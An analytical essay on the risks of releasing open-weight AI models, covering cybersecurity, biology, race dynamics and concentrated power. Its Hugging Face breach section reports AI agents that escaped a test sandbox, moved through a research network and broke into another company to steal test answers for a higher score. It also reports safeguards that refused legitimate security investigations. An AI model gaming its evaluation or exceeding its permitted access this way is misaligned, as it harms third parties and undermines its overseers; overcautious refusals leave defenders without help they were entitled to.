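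The gap between finding a flaw and fixing it is shortest when one person controls the whole system. Brockman asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check his personal website, and it found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes. He then told it to fix them, which took about an hour. It changed his security settings, removed an insecure piece of code and moved the site to a different host. A mistake would have taken down only his own site. A hospital can't let an AI move its patient records to a new host in an afternoon, and a company that finds a flaw in software it bought usually has to wait for the seller to fix it.

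Defenders also have to protect many separate organisations. When a widely used program has a flaw, its maker can write one repair and send it to every customer. But when organisations make mistakes in setting up their own systems, each has to find and correct its own. If 10,000 organisations have made such mistakes and 95% correct them, an attacker whose AI can check all 10,000 cheaply still has 500 to choose from. OpenAI has called on AI companies to provide significant funding, training and hands-on help to critical services that can't afford enough security staff. A downloadable model would help these services only if somebody there had time to use it and act on the results.

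Defenders can see inside their own systems, an advantage that doesn't depend on having the better model. Kapoor and colleagues expected AI to help defenders most here, because a model can read far more records of network activity than a person can, and attackers don't have those records.

Supporters of open models often compare them to the open-source operating system Linux, as *Media Monitor* (2026) notes in its summary of an MIT Technology Review article. A large community finds and repairs flaws in Linux. The comparison works for the code around a model, and outsiders can look for faults in the weights too. But Linux users install a repair because it protects them. If researchers discover that an open model helps people write attacks, and the developer publishes a corrected version, the attackers will keep the old one.

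### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a benefit to defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* quotes the company as saying that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and also needs an "open shield". Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control them. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai says its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some about 40 years old.

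That service is useful if the projects repair the flaws, but Z.ai didn't need to release the weights to provide it. The same is true of its offer to scan open-source projects with a GLM model on request.

Z.ai gave selected security partners access first. It planned to publish the weights about two weeks after announcing the model, but noze gives the release date as 25 August, so the partners had only eleven days. In that time they could look for the worst flaws in their own software, but could hardly repair them and get everyone to update. Z.ai also acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model after release.

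Training a model for defence can unintentionally make it better at attack. Z.ai added training tasks that rewarded its model for finding flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says this training also more than doubled the model's score at building exploits, which the company had not intended. If the two skills grow together like this, a developer can't release a model with only the defensive one.

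Brockman warned on 17 August that the next open-weight model, due at the end of the month, seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He didn't name the model, but The Next Web pointed out that his post linked to GLM-5.3. He thought defenders could still gain the advantage if they acted within months, by giving their security teams an AI agent and having it check their most exposed systems first. He recommended OpenAI's products but said competitors' tools would also work.

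Anthropic published its own findings on 29 September. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious people. This is a claim about marginal risk, because it concerns what attackers gained from the release. They conceded that defenders could use the same abilities.

Outside tests support what they say about the model's skill. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which is a problem for defenders too if they want to let it act autonomously on their own systems.

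These tests measured how well the model attacks, but not how many flaws defenders repaired with its help or how many break-ins they prevented, so they cannot show which side benefits more. On 6 October, six weeks after the release, Nathan Lambert pointed out in Interconnects that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, which he thought weakened the case for banning open models. The model was certainly capable enough, having produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, nearly as many as the 56 produced by Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

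Lambert's point is somewhat persuasive, because Brockman had predicted a rapid effect. But investigators could easily miss attacks that used a private copy. In Vehent's account of the autumn's ARTEX attacks, GLM-5.3 was secondary to a cheaper and weaker DeepSeek model. Attacks did rise from September, as Brockman expected, but GLM-5.3 does not seem to have been the main reason.

Attackers were using open tools before the GLM-5.3 weights came out. In mid-August the security firm Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reports. Like ARTEX, such agents can direct a closed model as well as an open one, so the attack is better evidence about open agent software than about open weights. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge researcher whom Hall interviewed, thinks much of the danger lies in the software around the model.

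Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, had already argued that denying attackers the strongest models was no longer enough. He wrote that open models could, among other things, help them find unknown software flaws where no one was watching and run long romance and investment scams with little human effort. The scams are a harder case for the fifth premise than the flaws, because a company can repair its software but nobody has a similar fix for lonely people trusting strangers.

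### The breach of Hugging Face

The clearest case of an open model helping a defender came in July 2026, when AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who had attacked it. OpenAI (2026), the other company involved, published its own account five days later.

The attackers were OpenAI's own models. The company was using ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to turn software flaws into working attacks, to measure how well several of its models could hack. These included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse and left off the filters it applies for customers.

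The test environment had no direct connection to the internet. The agents could only install software packages through an intermediary program called Artifactory. They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to get out of the test environment. They then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access.

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. They uploaded a dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how the site processes datasets, which let them run their own code on one of its servers. From there they collected login credentials, spread into several groups of internal machines over a weekend, and took test solutions from the company's main database. OpenAI found no sign that they were pursuing anything except a better score.

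Hugging Face discovered the break-in through its monitoring system, which uses a language model to pick out the alerts that matter. Several of these alerts together revealed the attack. The security team then had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions, some of them decoys. It first sent the records to commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one.

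The team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead, and finished in hours work that would normally have taken days. This also kept the records, which contained stolen credentials, inside the company. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

According to its later technical report, OpenAI realised on 20 July that its test was probably responsible. OpenAI identifies the research prototype as the main cause. It locked the prototype away and told the maker of Artifactory about the flaw. It also found that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training may have accidentally encouraged such behaviour. In one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit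 the systems around them.

Supporters of open models have good reason to cite this incident. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company's business depends on people sharing models, but in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026), an independent programmer, also calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software less secure. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes another team with a similar problem. Its request for a security scan of its own software set off Fable 5's safeguards, and GPT-5.6 Sol also refused to help.

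Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI's staff, speaking at the Black Hat security conference, called the breach "a glimpse into the near future of what attacks will look like". The attacking models rarely refused requests and had no filters, much like a downloaded model that someone has retrained not to refuse. If a developer released a model as strong as OpenAI's prototype for download, anyone with the hardware to run it could try the same attack on purpose.

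Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A provider could solve much of the problem by approving security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. This works only for teams approved before they need help, and only while the provider is willing. Hugging Face advised having a capable model ready on one's own machines. That is easier for an AI company than for a school. GLM-5.3, for example, has 753 billion weights, which would fill about 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte each.

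The defenders' model, GLM-5.2, was also much weaker at hacking than the model that attacked them. It scored less than half as much as GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, but it could read the attack records well enough. The breach therefore supports releasing models at about GLM-5.2's level. It gives much less support for releasing models that can build exploits, because Hugging Face didn't need that ability to investigate.

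Keeping a model closed didn't contain it either. Nobody outside OpenAI could download the prototype, and it still ended up in another company's database.

### Why biology is different

Someone with little training could use an open model to make and release a dangerous virus. Without AI, such attempts are rare and usually fail. It is difficult to estimate how many of those failed attempts would succeed with a model's help.

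One reply to the fear that open models will help attackers is that a lack of information isn't attackers' main obstacle. A 2023 study by Gopal and colleagues found that open models could give accurate information about viruses able to cause pandemics. Kapoor and colleagues object that the same information is on the internet, and that the study gave no evidence that open models add to the risk. They cite two 2024 studies, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues, which found that language models did not significantly improve access to the necessary information compared with the internet alone. They add that it may be better to stop an attack later, when the attacker needs materials and laboratory work.

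How much a model helps an attacker depends on which steps it helps with. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of finding the right information, a 20% chance of getting the materials, a 2% chance of doing the laboratory work correctly and a 10% chance of spreading the result. The chance of succeeding at all four is one in 5,000. A model that supplied perfect information would only double that. If the model also guided a beginner through the laboratory work, raising the 2% to 20%, the chance would be one in 250.

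The numbers are invented, but the disagreement is about the third one. The 2024 studies measured access to information, using models far weaker than today's, so they don't show how well a current model would coach someone through laboratory work. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss came closer to measuring this, because it included spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures. Human experts still did better than gpt-oss, but a model that beat them would remove much of the protection that attackers' lack of skill now gives.

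Amodei worries mainly that a sufficiently capable model could help people turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with easily available materials, while responding to a successful attack would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and produce COVID-19 vaccines. An open model might help scientists design a vaccine sooner, but it can't shorten the months needed to test the vaccine, build factories and vaccinate millions of people.

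He says that tests should settle this, and he runs a company that sells closed models. But the contrast with software doesn't depend on trusting him. Once Mozilla has fixed Firefox, it can copy the fix at almost no cost and get it to a user within minutes, whereas every dose of a vaccine has to be made, kept cold and given to somebody.

The open-closed lag is therefore far less useful against biological attacks. A five-month lag covers most of the work if defenders need seven months to repair their software, but it leaves them exposed for 31 months if they need three years to prepare for a new virus. Masks, clean indoor air and checks by companies that sell DNA would protect people against many viruses at once, but they would have to be in place before the open model came out.

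## Competitive pressure and the ability to slow down

A leading developer that sees a danger coming could stop until people are ready for it, as long as its lead is big enough. Bostrom objects to sharing research and source code mainly because it takes this option away. If every developer has the same algorithms, only compute and data can put one ahead of the rest, so more of them end up close to the front.

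### What a lead is good for

In Bostrom's example, a method for controlling an advanced AI takes six months to design, build and test, and developers can't start until the rest of the AI is finished. A developer that is a year ahead can do the work and still be first. If it is only one month ahead, a rival will have an equally strong AI five months before the controls are ready, and may not bother with controls.

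A lead also lets a developer accept a weaker system. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a large lead could run the slow version until researchers found a better method or governments agreed to ban the unsafe kind, but a developer with a small lead would be overtaken. Developers already lose customers in a similar way. When safeguards stopped commercial models from helping Hugging Face investigate its break-in, the company switched to GLM-5.2.

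The number of rivals matters, as well as how close they are. Bostrom expects that a large enough group of developers near the front will include at least one that goes ahead without adequate safeguards. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of refusing to wait, the chance that at least one refuses is 27% with three developers, 65% with ten, and 88% with twenty.

### A mathematical model of the race

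*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this worry. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of caution *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Caution slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

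In the simplest case there are two teams, and the one behind takes no precautions. The leader can then take precautions that slow it down by as much as its lead, or slightly less to avoid a tie.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Most caution it can take and still win | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |

A leader that cared only about safety would still cut its caution to these levels. If it had a lead of 0.1 and chose a caution of 0.5, it would lose, and the rival's AI would then certainly cause a disaster.

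In the full version, the rival also chooses how cautious to be, and its choice depends on how much it minds losing. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose both teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses caution *s*. If the second team lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, it must cut its own caution to *s* − *d*, which is also its chance of success. It prefers to lose as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*, so the leader can set *s* as high as *d*/*e*. With an enmity of 1, this gives the table above. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a caution of 0.2, and a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety.

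Armstrong and colleagues worked out the chance of disaster for different numbers of teams, levels of enmity and amounts of information. They assumed that each team's capability falls at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill matters more than risk-taking. For *µ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
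|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

In this model, more teams make a disaster more likely mainly because the teams are closer in capability. When *µ* is 1, the leader's capability exceeds the next team's by a third on average if there are two teams, and by a sixth if there are five. More teams can lower the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With *µ* = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak.

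Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival just behind it, has a definite reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing cuts them only moderately. Bostrom mentions this in a note to his paper on openness, because it counts against publishing what an AI can do even when the publication doesn't help anyone build one. But developers in 2026 can't go back to knowing nothing, since they can all test one another's released models. They can only choose how much more to disclose, and the table shows that knowing everyone's capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own if enmity is low.

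In this model, sharing algorithms brings more teams into the race and makes their capabilities more alike, and both changes raise the risk. But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to build trust, which would lower enmity. The leader's caution is *d*/*e*, the leader's advantage divided by enmity, so if openness halves the advantage from 0.4 to 0.2, enmity must also halve, from 1 to 0.5, to keep caution at 0.4.

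### Which assumptions produce the high risks

The 90% chance of disaster follows from the assumption that an AI built without precautions always causes a disaster, so it is not a forecast. If such an AI caused one only 10% of the time, the risk would be 9% with a lead of 0.1 and 2% with a lead of 0.8, so the smaller lead would still carry four and a half times the risk.

The rate at which caution reduces capability is also invented. Some precautions reduce it very little, and human feedback, which researchers developed partly for safety, made models sell better. If outsiders found a way to halve the capability lost to each unit of caution, a lead of 0.1 would allow a caution of 0.2. Bostrom thought outsiders might be especially useful for safety work, partly because they may be more altruistic than the developers. Openness could therefore shrink the lead but allow more caution for a given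 lead. To keep the allowed caution from falling, it would have to cut the capability lost per unit of caution by at least the same factor as it cut the lead.

The teams in this race also cannot make agreements or turn to an outside authority to enforce rules. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if teams trusted each other, they could agree to be more careful than competition would otherwise allow.

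The gradualist argument depends most on whether there is one race with one winner, whose AI settles everything. If AI improves in small steps, a developer that loses one round can try again in the next.

### Whether sharing reduces the motive to race

One reply to Bostrom is that people race less hard for a prize they will share anyway. Publishing research is a weak promise to share, since a developer can stop at any time. Shared ownership is harder to take back, and there is some evidence that it reduces racing. Microsoft and Amazon each have large investments in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, notes that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have said they are fine with others leading at the frontier. Siegler adds that this is easy to say for companies that aren't at the frontier, and that both still seem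 to be trying to build frontier models.

Releasing a model's weights gives competitors less than stock in its developer would. A company that loses the race can download the winner's old model, but it doesn't get the winner's profits or any say over what the winner builds next. A government that fears a rival state's AI will still fear it after the rival publishes an older version.

Another reply is that free models make leading less profitable. Suppose a company earns $1 billion a month from a new model until a free model matches it, and nothing afterwards. The company earns $12 billion if the free model takes twelve months to arrive but only $3 billion if it takes three, which gives investors much less reason to fund the race.

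But a shorter lag also makes it harder for the company to wait. If it delays its model by three months for safety tests and the free model still arrives on the original date, it loses $3 billion whichever lag applies, which leaves it $9 billion with the longer lag and nothing with the shorter one. Free models therefore reduce the reward for racing but make a pause more damaging for any company still racing. The pause costs less if followers need to copy the released model, because then the free model will be late too.

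### The reaction to Kimi K3

Investors and politicians could show which effect they expected when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Kimi K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a popular chatbot ranking and cost 40% less.

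The Nasdaq index of technology shares fell 1.4% the next day, during a sell-off that had already begun. An analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* expected pressure on the prices frontier labs can charge. In late August, Liu (2026) reported in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that OpenAI would cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models by 80% and 20%, and that Anthropic had dropped a planned price increase for Claude Sonnet 5.

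So free models reduce the profit from leading, but much of it remains. Liu also found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were Chinese. Customers still spent more on American models, and Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly thirty kinds of task. People seem willing to pay extra for the best model when the work is hard, which gives companies a reason to stay in the lead.

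Much of the commentary was about speed. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) described one view, that American companies had to move faster, and pointed out that the government's month of security vetting was slowing them down. It also discussed the alternative of keeping the strongest models off the market and using them only in-house, where nobody could distil them. Axios warned that tougher safety rules could slow American labs just as China sped up. Bostrom had predicted this pressure, and it came from an open-weight model that was still about three months behind.

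Politicians also talked about blocking the competitor. The German broadcaster DW reported that President Trump was threatening to cut off American access to Chinese models and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions. Dario Amodei said he had never advocated a ban on open weights. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, he conceded that a ban would shield companies like his from competition but said that had never been his goal.

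All this shows that people felt more pressure, but it doesn't show that any lab skipped a safety test because of Kimi K3. What OpenAI did over the next few weeks is evidence against that.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Defenders of openness can also argue that closed labs race anyway, and the best evidence for this comes from the labs' own employees. On 28 July, twelve days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI research might soon be automated and advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They said society might need more time, but each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated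 AI development".

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. Sutskever, who in 2016 had wanted OpenAI to share its research early on and become more closed later, also signed. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a total of 1,324 names by 2 August. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

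*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed the letter, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Hardly anyone from xAI seems to have signed. A slowdown needs every company near the front to take part, so the least willing company matters more than the average level of support.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of them want the option to pause, but not a pause itself. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI takeover for many years, thought the signatories had understated the danger. He objected to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which makes AI sound like a good thing that needs a little extra care, and he doubted that security measures or oversight could contain an AI that was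 rapidly improving itself.

Some signatories were blunter in their own comments. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competition by default rewards whoever is willing to "move fastest and accept the most risk". Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder to find.

A company's employees have some reason to say that it can't stop unilaterally, since this excuses it for carrying on. But they also know better than outsiders how their managers respond to competitors, and they were describing companies that keep their strongest models closed. Secrecy hadn't given any of these companies a comfortable lead. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had made their largest jumps in hacking ability in the same month, though neither company had shared weights.

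This weakens Bostrom's objection as an argument against current openness but doesn't refute it, because more sharing could still make a close race closer. If the leading labs published their best methods, companies that are now six months behind might soon be only two months behind.

### When no single step is decisive

A gradualist can say that Bostrom's objection assumes a prize that nobody will win. If AI improves in small steps, a company that is three months ahead gains three months of extra sales, and then the next round begins. In the race model, this means that a rival's success in one round harms the others little, so *e* is low and even a small lead allows plenty of caution.

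Gradual progress also makes Bostrom's six-month example less likely. He assumed that the control work couldn't start until the AI was finished. If this year's model closely resembles last year's, researchers can do much of that work on the earlier one. If they finish five of the six months' work that way, the developer has to pause for only one month, and a three-month lead is more than enough.

These are good replies as long as being ahead in one round doesn't help much in the next. AI that speeds up AI research could make this untrue. If the leader's models improve its next models faster than a rival's do, a small lead grows by itself, and the round in which this begins is decisive even though nobody sees a jump. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were worried about this kind of progress. As progress speeds up, a pause of fixed length also means forgoing more of it, just as a fixed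 lag does.

Many small races can add up to a large risk, too. Suppose the winner of each round cuts corners and so accepts a 2% chance of a serious accident. No one would call any single decision reckless, but over twenty rounds the chance of at least one serious accident is about 33%. Small accidents may teach developers to be more careful, which would lower the later risks, but developers may also get used to them.

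Gradual progress therefore weakens the objection a good deal while AI is far from automating its own development, but much less once it is close to doing so. Bostrom and Sutskever drew roughly the same line between sharing early and sharing late.

### OpenAI's pause

On 7 August, ten days after the statement, OpenAI announced that it was slowing down alone because it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its own safety framework required. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that by 18 August the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

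*OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a report by 杨 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds that the pause in Astra's training had lasted more than two weeks and that OpenAI's largest training run was still on hold. Altman said the pause had no single decisive cause, but the break-in at Hugging Face was one of the triggers. Pachocki said OpenAI already had monitoring tools that could have detected what the agents meant to do, but hadn't used them in that test because it had underestimated the system. That is a failure of caution, though he didn't blame it on competition.

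OpenAI paused when its open rivals were close. Moonshot had released Kimi K3's weights in late July, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in the middle of the pause. Anthropic's Fable 5 also topped several rankings. Siegler lists the cynical explanations: OpenAI may have wanted to shut out smaller competitors through regulation, to cut its spending before selling shares to the public, or to save scarce compute. He also takes seriously the possibility that the labs didn't like what they were seeing.

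Whatever the motive for the pause, OpenAI kept its place near the front. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the critical level. The same day, Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (2026) reported that the company planned to release the model with limited access to its advanced hacking features. That is a small version of Bostrom's handicap, since most customers wouldn't get everything the model could do. By November, Astra was among the models that could finish a week's worth of human work.

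### How long a pause could last

A three-month lead is long enough for a pause of a few weeks, but not for Bostrom's six months. If the closed leaders stopped for six months and Moonshot continued at its current pace, Moonshot would catch up after three months and be three months ahead by the end. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. With a nine-month lead, the closed leaders would still be three months ahead after a six-month pause.

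However, Moonshot might not be able to keep up that pace. Once it reached the point where the leaders had stopped, it would have nobody to copy and would have to make the next discoveries itself, with far less compute. Nobody has tested how much this would slow it down. If its speed halved from that point, Moonshot would be only a month and a half ahead after six months.

The leaders' nearest competitors are other closed companies, so no company could pause for as long as the open-closed lag unless the others paused too. If the American government could make its own companies pause, closed and open, the next obstacle would be Chinese developers. Raschka puts their best open-weight model about three months ahead of the best American one. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with, because other countries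 would follow.

Such an agreement would have to cover training as well as release. If it stopped only the closed companies, defenders would lose the head start they now get from closed models being ahead of open ones. Open weights make enforcement harder, because anyone with a copy can keep training it in private. But a shortage of compute keeps most downloaders from reaching the frontier, so inspectors would have fewer of them to watch. Semafor estimates that the machines needed just to run the most capable version of Kimi K3 cost several million dollars, and training a better model would take many more machines.

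Each side would also need to know what the other was doing, because teams that want to stop can't otherwise check that a rival has stopped. Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge generally makes a race more dangerous than complete ignorance does, but the teams in their model had no way to agree to stop. Bostrom suggested a neutral third party that could monitor progress at several organisations. Wolfe wants companies to be more open about their training runs and internal use of AI, which they could do without publishing their weights or methods.

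## Concentrated power and outside scrutiny

A coordinated pause would leave the strongest AI with a few companies and the governments that supervise them. They might use it to keep everyone safe, but they could also use it for their own benefit. The fourth premise of the gradualist argument, that comparable systems held by many parties check one another, supports releasing weights more directly than the other premises do. A developer that keeps its weights private can withdraw a dangerous model, but it can also withdraw a useful one or refuse it to people it dislikes. Once the weights are public, it can do none of these things, which helps criminals but also protects anyone with reason to fear the developer.

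### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Nvidia and 24 other companies and organisations published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They argued that open weights create competition among developers and among sellers of chips, cloud computing and applications, which lowers prices and spreads the gains from AI. They called the leading closed models "single points of failure" that somebody could breach or misuse, or that could fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They wrote that open weights let many researchers examine a model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards. They conceded that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

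A single point of failure can be a service or a model. If a company's service goes down, all its customers lose it at once, which they can avoid by running copies of the model on their own machines. But if the model has a hidden flaw, every copy has it too. Ten thousand companies that run the same open model are no safer from that flaw than ten thousand customers of one closed service, and each has to install the corrected version itself. Protection from shared flaws requires models from different developers.

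The signatories supported their claim about inspection only by comparing AI with open-source software. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which didn't sign, disputed the claim, saying that open weights don't necessarily make safeguards easier to develop (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*).

Reports conflict on whether Google signed the open-weights letter, because companies kept adding their names. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) correctly reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed at first. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories a day later, including OpenAI. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, Google joined that weekend. A later copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI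 Leadership*, on Microsoft's site lists about 270 names, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

Most signatories had something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Forlini notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, partly by designing their own chips. Companies that run downloaded models usually can't design their own. Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, told Forlini that it would welcome price pressure from Chinese models. All the model developers among the first 25 signatories already published weights.

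Anthropic's refusal to sign also fits its business of selling closed models, although Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models too, and they signed. Forlini suspects that OpenAI was worried about the government deciding which models companies may offer. Signing was also easy, because the letter didn't commit anyone to releasing anything. The number of signatures therefore shows how many companies opposed a ban, but it is weak evidence that open weights are safer.

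### Many AIs as a balance of power

When Musk and Altman argued in 2015 that many AIs would restrain a dangerous one, they assumed the others would be on our side. Bostrom agrees that closer competition makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI, but he doubts that having many AIs would keep them under human control. He points out that modern humans competed with one another for a very long time, and this did little to protect the other human-like species that lived alongside them.

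The AIs may also fail together. Suppose five AIs guard a power grid, and each has a 10% chance of missing a certain kind of attack. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 attacks. If they are copies of one model that make the same mistakes, all five will miss it once in ten. AIs from different developers would probably fall in between.

Openness has two opposite effects on this risk. It allows more developers to build strong AIs, but it also encourages them to start from the same code, or now from the same weights. Bostrom couldn't say which effect would be larger. A single developer could deliberately make several AIs and keep them equally strong, but they would probably be even more alike. Distillation adds a problem Bostrom didn't discuss. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable, as the US government's science adviser alleges, the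 two models may share some faults even though rival companies built them.

Even AIs without a common flaw can cause trouble by reacting to one another. Bostrom's example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices plunged within minutes while simple trading programs bought and sold. More advanced AIs could also cooperate against people.

Bostrom describes a world in which a balance of power among AIs might work. The AIs have different goals, and none can take over, alone or in a coalition. They compete for human customers as companies do. But companies compete peacefully because a state enforces the law, so this world would need a state stronger than the AIs. Without one, he suggests, people might be more like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which had to ally with a powerful neighbour and hope it won.

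Bostrom's last objection is that a balance of power makes it harder for the world to act together. Suppose it becomes cheap to engineer a microbe that devastates the natural environment, but protecting against it remains extremely expensive. If many independent groups have the technology, one of them will probably release the microbe eventually, by accident or as blackmail. Bostrom therefore sees advantages in a *singleton*, a world order that can settle such problems at the highest level. A singleton could represent a great many people, so he isn't arguing for rule by a small group. But it could also be a tyranny, with no rival powers left to resist it.

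Open weights make it harder to secure an agreement not to misuse an existing model, because it has to include everyone who can run a copy. They are less of an obstacle to an agreement to stop training stronger models, which has to include only those with enough compute to train them.

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and had to withdraw them that Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a government letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched the models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed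 the letter came from the Commerce Department.

The government didn't publish the order or explain its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the department most likely used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters about shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one that covered all foreigners everywhere.

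Anthropic understood the reason for the order to be a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5. It called the finding minor and agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent legal process. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes why some people suspected another motive. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose and sought exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. While the order was secret, outsiders had little way to tell which explanation was right.

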